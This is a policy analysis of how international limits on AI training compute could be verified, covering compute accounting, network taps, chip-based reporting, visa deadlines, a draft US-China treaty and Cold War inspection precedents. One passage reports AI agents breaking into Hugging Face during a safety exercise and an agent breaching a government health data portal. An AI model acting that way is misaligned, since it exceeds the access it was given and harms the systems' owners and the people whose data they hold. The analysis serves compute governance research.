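In compute accounting, a data centre's operator lists every job its chips have run. Inspectors check the list and work out how much computing time remains unexplained. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm jobs that used 6.8 million of them, 400,000 remain unexplained. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, that is enough for about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. This is too little to break a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but two such months in a row would be enough, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained time across months.

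Inspectors need more accurate accounts of chip use in larger data centres. A data centre with 100,000 chips can perform 10^24 FLOP in less than 1% of its monthly chip-hours, so inspectors enforcing that limit would have to account for more than 99% of them. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the operator could leave a tenth of its chip-hours unexplained for almost ten months before they could add up to a violation.

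Inspectors also need to know that the listed jobs are real. They could ask for copies of a model saved at different stages of training, repeat the steps between two copies, and check whether the result matches the later one. Repeating 1% of a 10^26 FLOP training run would take about a month on 1,000 chips. The operator would also have to share code and data that it may regard as its most valuable secrets or that its government may have classified.

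The Oxford report proposes building a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. Special-purpose hardware in the host's data centres would record evidence of what the chips did, and the shared centre would check it without revealing the code or data to either side. Harack and colleagues believe that a few years of serious effort could make this work, but they rate rules on data-centre computations as unverifiable today. If the shared centre were in a neutral country, the host couldn't close it by refusing visas, but could still stop sending it evidence.

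The recording hardware could include sensors that measure a cluster's power use and compare it with what the declared job should need. Network taps, devices attached to the connections between chips, could copy the data passing through and flag traffic that doesn't fit the declared job. Chips might also keep secure logs of their own activity. These logs would reveal the most, but the inspectorate would have to trust the company that made the chips, and owners might have to replace the insecure chips they already have.

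Inspectors might also be able to prevent large training runs without reading any code. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model, but a finished model can answer questions with much less outside traffic. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest grouping chips, for instance in sets of 128, and allowing only a slow connection between each set and everything else. One set working alone would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. New training methods that exchange less data would weaken this limit, and inspectors would have to check that nobody had added a faster cable.

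Baker and colleagues combine several of these methods in six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so the others would still work if one failed. Baker and colleagues warn that a host could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a list of open problems.

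The layers are less independent of one another if the host refuses to cooperate. Taps and sensors must be installed in the host's data centres, and people must go there to check the chips' security features. Inspectors can interview only the staff whom the host lets them meet. A government that closed its border to inspectors could therefore weaken four of the six layers at once, leaving whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as the main sources of new information.

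### Why remote equipment needs visitors

A network tap can send data abroad every hour, but someone has to connect it first. That person also has to check that the tap covers every relevant cable and that the host has not left a route around it. Cameras need a clear view of every door, and power meters need to cover every supply to the building. The host's own technicians could do the wiring, but the inspectorate would then have to trust them or send someone to check their work.

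Manufacturers could build reporting features into new chips, which would reduce the work at each data centre. But the host may already own hundreds of thousands of chips without them. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one type of add-on device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress towards secure on-chip mechanisms, and thought that two to five more years was the most relevant estimate. A host that makes its own chips would also have to let inspectors into its factories, or other governments could not be sure that the features worked as promised.

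Equipment also fails, and operators replace broken servers, add racks and rewire networks. If a data centre changed 2% of its equipment every month, almost half of what inspectors had approved would be different after 32 months without a visit (1 − 0.98^32 ≈ 0.48). The remaining devices might still be sending accurate reports, but the inspectorate would be less and less sure that the reports covered the whole site.

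Remote inspectors also cannot easily tell a technical fault from obstruction. If a tap stops sending data, the host can blame a power cut, and inspectors will probably have to visit to find out whether that is true. The host can instead keep the equipment running but withhold the data, as Iran did with the IAEA's recordings.

The table sets out how far each method depends on entry to the country.

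| Method | What it detects | Entry needed | What remains if visas stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large buildings, substations, cooling equipment and heat | Never | The method continues unchanged |
| Power data | Unusual electricity use and a rough ceiling on computing | Never for power lines seen from above; repeatedly for meters on site | Outside estimates, plus any readings the host still sends |
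| Chip sales and shipping records | How many chips a country has bought | Never for foreign records; repeatedly for the host's own factories | Foreign records, which miss smuggled and home-made chips |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites, false declarations and banned training | Never | The method continues if insiders can still communicate safely |
| Inspection of declared sites | Missing, extra or substituted chips | Repeatedly | The last count, which goes out of date |
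| Searches for undeclared sites | Whether a suspicious building contains AI chips | Once for each site, at short notice | The evidence that raised the suspicion |
| Cameras and seals | Movement of chips between visits | Once to install, then repeatedly | Camera images while the host allows them; nobody can check the seals |
| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't match the declared job | Once to install, then repeatedly | Reports that become harder to trust |
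| Chip-based reporting | A chip's location or a banned use | Never to install it in new chips made abroad; repeatedly to check for tampering | Reports from chips that remain connected and secure |

Methods that do not require entering the host state work best for finding large sites. Nearly all the methods that show what a site's chips are doing require repeated visits. Whistleblowers are the exception, but an inspectorate cannot count on one coming forward when it needs information. If the host stopped issuing visas to inspectors, other governments would probably still know roughly how much computing power it had, but they would gradually lose track of how the host was using it.

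### A training run and a visa deadline

Suppose a host state has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and that they average 40% of this speed because they spend some of their time waiting for data. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4). A training run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, then takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

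The time changes in proportion to the size of the run and the number of chips.

| Size of training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |

If an AI agreement gave the host 30 days to issue visas for each visit, the host could start a 10^26 FLOP run the day it received a request, finish the run, and still issue the visas on time.

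The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host state 30 days to issue visas, counted from when it receives the inspector list, not from each visit. The 30 days would therefore cause this problem mainly for newly listed inspectors, or if negotiators copied the time limit without also requiring visas in advance.

A host that broke the rule could gain far more time. The OPCW's full talks with Syria stopped for 32 months. In that time, the example cluster could complete 33 consecutive training runs of 10^26 FLOP, or a single run of more than 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A stall that long could cover the development of several generations of models.

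These figures cover only the time the chips spend calculating. Developers also need weeks or months to prepare data, run smaller experiments and test the result. Whistleblowers or intelligence agencies might notice something in that time, but a host that expected to break an agreement could prepare before it refused any visas.

Inspectors who arrived late would also find less than they would at a weapons site. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single portable drive. The chips keep no lasting trace of having trained it. The host could copy the model to another building, delete the original and be using the chips to answer customers' questions by the time inspectors arrived. The inspectors could examine logs, electricity bills and any sensor records, but the host would have had a month or more to prepare those as well.

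### The draft treaty's resident inspectors

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would avoid this delay by having inspectors on site before training starts. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and developers had already used more than that to train at least 50 models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are present at the data centre. Either country's inspectors can withhold approval or ask for changes. Developers must show them the training code and data, but the inspectors may not take any data away.

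The draft would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared data centre under continuous monitoring. This limit is very low, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. But it sets no deadline for visas, and it leaves many other details to annexes that negotiators would write later.

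Under the draft, a training run in the monitored range cannot lawfully begin until inspectors have approved it in person. A run can also be refused if the developer withholds data from them. A host that delayed inspectors' visas would therefore bear much of the harm itself, which gives it a reason to issue them quickly. Under most weapons agreements, by contrast, a factory may keep working while the two sides argue over a visa.

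The draft applies a similar rule to chips already in use. If the monitoring methods cannot show that the chips comply, the host must switch them off, and inspectors or approved equipment must confirm that they stay off. This rule is hard to apply if the host has expelled all the inspectors, because nobody would be there to check. Satellites might show a large data centre cooling down, but not whether a few racks were still running. The draft also mentions chips that the treaty's governing council could disable remotely. These would reduce the need for access, but a government might hesitate to run its hospitals or army on chips that a rival could help disable.

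The draft calls searches for undeclared sites "challenge inspections", as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The host must grant access within 24 hours, and officials from another country may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. In a day, 100,000 chips could do more than three times the computation that the 10^24 limit allows, but other governments would probably already know about a site that large. A hidden site is more likely to have 1,000 chips or fewer, and 1,000 chips would take about a month to reach the limit. Scher and colleagues assume faster chip settings and calculate about 12 days. For sites of that size, 24 hours is a reasonable deadline.

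The procedure for ordering a search is weaker. At first, the governing council would have only two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every challenge inspection, so either could veto a search of its own territory. The host must also approve the members of the inspection team. The draft calls for lists of approved inspectors but does not specify what happens if a host approves too few. It also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If a host spread 100,000 chips over 20 hidden sites of 5,000 chips each, inspectors would use up the year's allowance by visiting each site once.

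If a host refused access anyway, another government could complain. The host would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain its refusal. The council could then demand more monitoring, require the host to give up chips or call for sanctions. These decisions would also need consensus, so the United States and China could each block a decision against itself.

The draft allows any member, as a last resort, to take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, without the council's prior approval. The member would need credible evidence that the target was developing, or about to develop, superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The draft does not specify whether a refusal to admit inspectors would count as evidence. Baker and colleagues note that governments could presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate. That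 would discourage refusal, but it could also lead to attacks on innocent hosts. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s even though it probably had very little to hide.

The draft also lists visa bans among the milder penalties that should normally come before Protective Actions. Governments would have to exempt inspectors from these bans. Otherwise, a penalty meant to restore inspectors' access could end that access in both countries. The United States imposed a similar penalty in 2023, when it revoked Russian inspectors' visas.

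### How AI inspections differ from weapons inspections

An AI cluster can switch from answering customers' questions to training a banned model as soon as its operator loads a different program, without any visible change in the building. Converting a chemical plant to produce nerve agents, by contrast, may require new equipment and several months. An inspection of an AI cluster therefore gives little assurance about the following week, which is the main reason proposals rely so heavily on continuous monitoring.

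Much of the evidence also consists of digital records, which the host can alter without leaving physical marks. The operator could guard against this by sending the inspectorate a short digital fingerprint of its logs every day. If anyone later changed the logs, they would no longer match the fingerprint. But a fingerprint does not show that the logs were accurate when the operator wrote them. Inspectors would still need sensors, repeated calculations or their own observations to check the logs against what the chips did.

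The same chips also have many lawful uses, so finding them proves less than finding a rocket filled with sarin. Even 10,000 undeclared AI chips could be used to design medicines or run a bank's customer service. Under the draft treaty, failing to declare the chips would itself be a violation, but under an agreement that limited only training, inspectors would have to show what the chips had been doing.

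A data centre's lawful uses give an honest host more reasons to object to inspection. The site may hold patients' records, customers' messages and the models on which a company's value depends, sometimes on the same machines. At sensitive sites, the draft treaty would give foreign inspectors less physical access and allow more automated monitoring, a form of managed access. This would make it easier for a government to open a military data centre to inspection, but checks there would rely most on automated monitoring, the least ready technology.

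AI inspectors would have some advantages over weapons inspectors, because the largest training runs need thousands of expensive chips, specialised suppliers and a lot of electricity, while a small group can make a biological weapon in an ordinary laboratory. But Harack and colleagues base their plans on the pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to spread training across small, distant sites with little loss of efficiency. Scher and colleagues also cite research suggesting that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by about two thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a developer could do with about 3,700 chips what once took 100,000 (100,000 ÷ 3^3). The smaller site would be harder to find by satellite, and inspectors would need the host's permission to search more buildings.

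## The argument that AI inspections fail when the host is unwilling

Most of the methods that could show what AI chips are computing need people to visit the host's data centres repeatedly. A sceptic might therefore say that no agreement to limit training compute should rely on foreign inspectors. The case for this view has four premises:

1. Inspectors need the host's cooperation from beginning to end.
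2. Nobody can compel the United States or China, the countries with the most AI computing power, to admit inspectors.
3. Both governments have strong reasons to refuse.
4. No other evidence would make either government confident enough that the other was complying.

The sceptic concludes that an agreement based on foreign inspections will not hold.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A government with strong reasons to refuse inspectors may have stronger reasons to accept them, and it may accept them for years before it changes its mind. The sceptic also has to show that the government will refuse early enough to ruin the agreement.

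### Cooperation without goodwill

The claim that inspectors need constant cooperation is even more plausible for AI than for weapons. An inspector at a chemical plant can take a sample from a pipe without the manager's help. In a data centre, the inspector sees rows of identical machines and has to ask somebody to log in, hand over the code and data for a training run, and explain why a job stopped halfway through. A manager could waste most of a visit by answering every question slowly and literally, without refusing anything.

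An "unwilling" host may dislike inspections but accept them in return for something, or it may have decided to stop them altogether. Russia and the United States probably disliked having each other's officers count warheads at their bases, yet they carried out 328 inspections because each wanted to inspect the other in return. The argument applies only to a host that has decided to stop inspections, as Russia had by the end of 2022.

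Inspectors can also learn something from a host that obstructs them. UNSCOM compared foreign sales records with the growth media Iraq had declared, and an AI inspectorate could do much the same with chips. This might reveal that chips were missing from the declaration, but not what the declared chips were doing. The premise that inspections fail when the host is unwilling therefore mostly holds for checks on how a host uses its chips.

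### The veto and the courts

The Security Council ordered Iraq to accept inspectors in 1991, but it could not do the same to the United States or China. Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, such an order needs the votes of nine of the Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members, which include both countries, can veto it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so either government could veto an order to open its own data centres. It could also veto an order against a friendly country that hosted data centres for its companies.

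Going to court would not avoid the veto. In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by, among other things, laying mines near Nicaragua's ports. The UN Charter lets a state that wins a case at the court ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so, and in October the United States vetoed the resolution. China rejected an arbitral tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, and nobody has enforced it.

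Military force is hardly an option between two countries with nuclear weapons. The premise is therefore right if compulsion means an enforceable order. But governments depend on each other, so they often do things that nobody can order them to do.

### Mutual dependence

In November 2026 the United States and China were each using exports that the other needed to put pressure on it. The United States had just tightened its restrictions on AI chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China had earlier suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals with military and electronic uses, and that suspension was due to expire later that month.

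Either government could in principle make such supplies depend on inspections, much as the US Congress tied Chinese companies' stock market listings to inspections of their auditors. But the threat of losing AI chips is weak while the United States already withholds its best ones, and it may be getting weaker. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they could get under licence, because China was trying to develop its own. He added that China was probably many years behind, which suggests that an offer of better chips could still tempt it.

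Dependence restrains a government only if it cares enough about what it would lose later. Suppose an agreement is worth one unit a month to a government that expects it to last five years. The government would lose 60 units by breaking the agreement at the start, so it would not break it for a gain of 20. But if its leaders believe that a lead in AI would settle the contest permanently, they may value that lead at far more than 60. The restraint also weakens with time, because a government with a year of the agreement left has only 12 units to lose.

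President Donald Trump has talked as if AI were that kind of contest. "But whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters in November, using his administration's name for AI, "super intelligence" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). A leader who fully believed this would worry little about losing trade or access to the other side's data centres. But Trump may have meant it mostly as a slogan, since he was trying that same week to keep trade with China stable.

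### Countries that import their chips

Suppliers have much more influence over other countries that run data centres on imported chips. Most of these countries have no veto on the Security Council, and none can easily replace American chips with its own.

The United States has already used its control of the chip supply to ask for access to data centres abroad. In 2024 the Commerce Department created a scheme that lets approved foreign data centres receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment, provided their operators agree to visits by US officials. In November 2025 it authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Neither arrangement verifies a limit on training, but both show that hosts will accept conditions to get chips.

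The United States also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, under rules that Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) dates to 16 November 2026. The rules extend to chips that Chinese companies might rent in data centres outside China, according to a Reuters report relayed by UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*. Previously, a Chinese developer that could not buy a chip could still train a model on one in another country without importing it.

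To enforce rules of this kind, American officials need to know who is really renting the chips. The owner of a data centre in Southeast Asia might, for example, rent 5,000 chips to a newly registered local company without knowing that the company is acting for somebody else. Officials might learn this from payment records or the customer's network traffic, and a host state that wanted more chips would have reason to help them.

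A supplier that withholds future shipments cannot easily recover the chips it has already delivered. A host that already had 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, long before it felt any shortage. The penalty would grow slowly after that. If the rest of the world doubled its stock of chips every year and the host's stayed the same, the host's share would fall to about a quarter of its original level in two years. This could deter a government that hopes to build an AI industry, but it would not stop one that only wanted to complete a single run.

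American leverage would also do little to help China check what American companies were doing in places such as the Gulf. Chinese inspectors would need visas from the host country and cooperation from the company. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is a precedent, since it covered American missiles based in Western Europe. In December 1987 Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, West Germany and Britain signed an agreement with the United States to let Soviet inspectors visit the bases. The United States owned the missiles, supported the inspections and secured its allies' consent. An American government that wanted an AI agreement could probably do the same with countries that buy American chips, but without its support China would have much less influence over them.

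### Reasons to refuse in 2026

Both governments have ordinary reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of AI data centres. An inspector could report a site's weaknesses to people who plan cyberattacks, or recognise a training method that a company has spent years developing. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as exporting it to that person's country. Letting Chinese inspectors read the code for an advanced American model might therefore require an export licence.

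American restrictions on AI models tightened in 2026. In April the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software weaknesses, and it did not release the model publicly. It later refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). A government that will not let foreigners use a model is unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors who want to examine how it was trained.

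Chinese companies were also wary in July, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, sent a delegation to Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, its first such visit in seven years. The delegation met officials, think tank experts and business representatives, but several leading technology companies would not meet them, which the commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, called "itself a data point" (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*).

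This is limited evidence about how China would treat inspectors. The delegation had no treaty right to visit anyone and was gathering material for a report on China's military, economic and technological development. At the time, the United States was also accusing the Chinese company Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. Many American companies would decline to meet a Chinese parliamentary delegation in similar circumstances. Analysts told Razdan that the refusals reflected Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy, but outsiders can't easily tell whether officials discouraged the meetings or the companies avoided them on their own. Either way, the visitors entered the country but could not get into the companies they most wanted to see.

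The two governments' public statements show why each might reject foreign oversight. At the November summit of Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI or anything that would "control or stifle" it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. After the summit he was more flexible, saying that he and President Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not any that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (quoted by Frudd). A treaty that capped the size of training runs would probably not meet that condition.

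Beijing has accepted international governance of AI more readily in principle, but it wants the United Nations to lead. Asked in September whether a dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI globally, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN to be the "main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On 16 November another spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded to a declaration on AI signed by the United States and nine other countries. She said that countries should not form closed and exclusive groups over AI, according to the Chinese news service Yicai.

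This position leaves room for inspectors from an international body, which China already accepts for chemicals and some nuclear sites. But it also lets China support strong global governance without saying what access it would grant. A government can favour a UN role for years while negotiators argue over the new body's membership and headquarters.

Neither country's position is fixed. Trump's party lost ground in the November midterm elections. That month, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay about the danger of losing control of AI (VOA). Her view was far from American policy at the time, but a ten-year agreement would have to survive at least two presidential elections.

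### The September agreement and the November talks

The strongest evidence against a flat refusal is that the US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risks. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a first exchange in September 2026. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the official Chinese account in China Daily, called the discussions candid, in-depth and constructive. At a summit in Washington a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

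Both governments described the dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). That wording doesn't limit either country's AI development or give anyone access to its data centres. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents the incident channel would cover and what each side would tell the other.

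Experts told VOA how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, which might require technical staff. One likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breaking into computers in the other country. Agents had already broken into computers elsewhere. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

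A channel like this requires no visas, because each government reports on events at home. That makes it easier to accept than inspections, but each government has to take the other's reports on trust. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. To protect itself, a government that had suffered a real accident might choose to show its rival the computer logs, or even invite an expert to examine them.

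Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Such a promise is easier to apply to nuclear weapons than to AI on the battlefield, because commanders very rarely decide to use nuclear weapons. But a promise about either would be hard to check from outside, and Trump and Xi seem to have made this one without asking for inspections.

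The second round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and officials from both sides had been settling the agenda and participants. Bessent had said he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Three days before the planned meeting, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. By early December, news reports had not made clear whether the meeting took place on that date or what it produced.

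Even a successful meeting would have been little evidence of whether governments would accept inspections, because inspections were not on the public agenda. Whether the meetings continue does matter, since governments that cannot meet regularly are unlikely to agree on short-notice visits. Regular talks would also let officials get to know the people they might one day have to admit.

### Modest exchanges and shared danger

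MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, think the dialogue should not aim for an arms control agreement. They want technical experts to discuss a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI failures that could damage essential services. The experts would compare how they test models and reduce such risks. Export controls and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. The experts could discuss how to make open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, more secure, but the United States should not use the talks to press China to abandon or restrict them.

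They support this partly by citing a failed meeting between the United States and China in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander also cite a success from later that year, when President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each government wanted this rule for itself, so neither had to verify the other's compliance before adopting it.

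The nuclear example helps explain both the appeal and the limits of the proposal. A government benefits from keeping its own nuclear weapons under human control, and from preventing its own AI models from helping terrorists make a virus, whatever its rival does. But a government that limits its largest training runs while its rival doesn't may fall behind. Limits on training compute are therefore the kind of promise that governments want inspectors to verify. Technical exchanges cannot replace that verification, but they might prepare for it by giving both countries the same vocabulary and tests.

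Chris McGuire, a former US official, has called for agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. But he thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the current US-China relationship can support. Kyle Chan of Brookings said that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan was describing the politics of 2026, and the best objection to his forecast is that a serious accident could change them.

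Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington research group, expects deadly AI mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider" (VOA). Such a shared danger would change what a government gets from an agreement. If both governments feared losing control of their own models, each would want the other to slow down, even if it also wanted to win. Each would also have a reason to prove its own restraint, because otherwise the other might stop holding back.

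The Cold War gives this idea only partial support. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within a year they had set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests, but they could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year to check for underground tests, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. The Soviet government regarded inspections as a cover for spying, and the crisis did not change that view.

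The Soviet position changed more than twenty years later, under Mikhail Gorbachev. In September 1986, the Soviet Union signed an agreement in Stockholm that gave European countries, the United States and Canada the right to inspect each other's military exercises. A host could not refuse the first three inspections each year and had to let inspectors in within 36 hours of a request. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles followed in 1987. New leadership and a struggling economy probably contributed more to the change than fear of war, which had existed throughout.

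During the missile negotiations, the United States demanded inspections at very short notice, almost anywhere. When the Soviets showed that they might agree, American officials worried about Soviet inspectors at their own secret sites and companies, and in August 1987 they reduced the demand. An American government might have similar doubts about opening its own data centres if China unexpectedly offered to open its data centres.

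These events show that a government's reasons for refusing inspectors can weaken, sometimes within a couple of years. But they don't support waiting for a disaster. The Cuban crisis led to a hotline quickly but to inspections only a generation later, and a similar delay would be very long for AI.

### How much confidence is enough

Whether inspection is the only way to get enough confidence depends on what the agreement limits. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers. They verified the freeze entirely with satellites and other national technical means, which worked because missile silos and submarines are large and hard to hide. An AI agreement could likewise limit things that outsiders can see, such as very large data centres.

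But governments may then compete in whatever the agreement leaves out. The 1972 agreement did not limit warheads, which satellites could not count, and both countries kept putting several on each missile. A limit on large data centres might similarly lead developers to spread their chips across smaller ones, or to work harder on methods that need less computing. The outcome was worse under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

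Defenders of inspection agreements can reply that a refusal is itself a warning. The more often an honest host would also refuse, the weaker that warning is.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating. It expects a cheating host to refuse inspectors 90% of the time and an honest host 5% of the time. If the rival refuses, the chance that it is cheating rises to about 82% (0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.04)). If honest hosts would instead refuse 60% of the time, because they fear spying or are angry about export controls, a refusal raises the chance only to about 27% (0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48)).

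| Chance that an honest host refuses | Chance of cheating before a refusal | Chance of cheating after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 82% |
| 20% | 20% | 53% |
| 60% | 20% | 27% |

In this example, the better a host's excuses are, the less its rival learns from a refusal. The United States and China have many good excuses in 2026, so a refusal would be hard to interpret. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after it had destroyed its weapons, and its case shows how serious the consequences of misreading a refusal can be. An agreement that protected commercial and military secrets well would give honest hosts fewer reasons to refuse, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of cheating.

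Outside evidence could also make a refusal more suspicious. If satellites showed a large new data centre and an engineer reported an undeclared training run, a refusal to open the site would be much more alarming than either report alone. The premise is therefore too strong in general. But it is nearly true for a limit on individual training runs, because with today's methods outside evidence can rarely show what a known data centre is computing.

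### A weaker conclusion

The sceptic is right that neither the United States nor China can be sure of getting inspectors into the other's data centres, and that no court or Security Council vote would change this. But the sceptic goes too far in treating today's reasons to refuse as permanent. New START worked for nine years between two governments that could not compel each other and were on bad terms for most of that time. An AI agreement that lasted as long would be valuable even if it then failed.

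Refusals are likely enough that negotiators would have to plan for them. Even a 1% chance each month that one of the two governments would stop inspections would mean about a 45% chance of a stoppage within five years (1 − 0.99^60). The damage would depend on how quickly the other side noticed, what it could still see, and how far the refusing government could get before anyone responded. With enough chips, a government could complete a very large training run in a month, so a response that took as long as the OPCW's dispute with Syria would come far too late.

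The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the sceptic's: the United States and China should not accept a limit on training compute that is safe only while inspectors have access. A country that could fall far behind before it could react to a sudden refusal would be wiser not to sign, however good the inspection rules looked. But if it could detect the refusal at once and catch up in time, inspections would be worth having for as long as they lasted.

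Inspections could be more reliable in countries that depend on imported chips, because a country that refused inspection would lose future supplies. That holds only while the supplier wants the inspections and the host has no other good source of chips. China's effort to build its own chip industry could eventually weaken both conditions by giving these countries another seller and the United States a reason to ask less of its customers.

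## Agreement terms that limit the effect of a refusal

An agreement cannot stop a determined government from closing its border to inspectors, but its terms can remove the host's easier excuses, keep some inspectors in the country after a refusal, or reduce what the host gains by refusing. Governments have tried several of these terms in weapons inspections, while others exist only as proposals for AI.

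### Pools, limits on rejections and substitutes

A host could accept a large pool of inspectors when the agreement takes effect and give them all multi-year visas. The inspectorate would then pick each team from that pool without needing a new visa decision. The CWC works roughly this way, but its visa rule arguably did not cover a team sent to discuss Syria's declaration. If the rule had covered everyone the OPCW sent for any purpose, the expert whom Syria refused in 2021 might well have held a valid visa. Syria would then have had to revoke it to keep the expert out, which is harder to present as ordinary visa procedure.

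The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 let each side name many more inspectors than it could post. Its inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed a list of up to 200 people for at most 30 posts beside the other side's missile plant. The host had 20 days to object to a name, and silence counted as acceptance. Within 30 days of receiving the list, the host had to issue visas valid for at least two years.

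A large pool of inspectors with valid visas protects the inspectorate from a host that stops issuing new ones. If 200 inspectors held two-year visas that expired at an even rate, more than 20 months would pass before fewer than 30 were valid. A host could still revoke every visa in a day, but it could not pass that off as a delay. A large pool would not have resolved Russia's complaint in 2022 that its inspectors had no way to fly to the United States. Negotiators would need written promises from the countries along the route to address that problem.

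The host could also accept the pool and then remove the best inspectors, as Iran did with the IAEA's enrichment specialists in 2023. A limit on the number of rejections would prevent this. The INF protocol set no such limit, but it restricted the reasons for removing accepted inspectors, chiefly to crimes, past expulsions and breaches of the inspection rules. However, the host itself decided whether an inspector had broken the rules.

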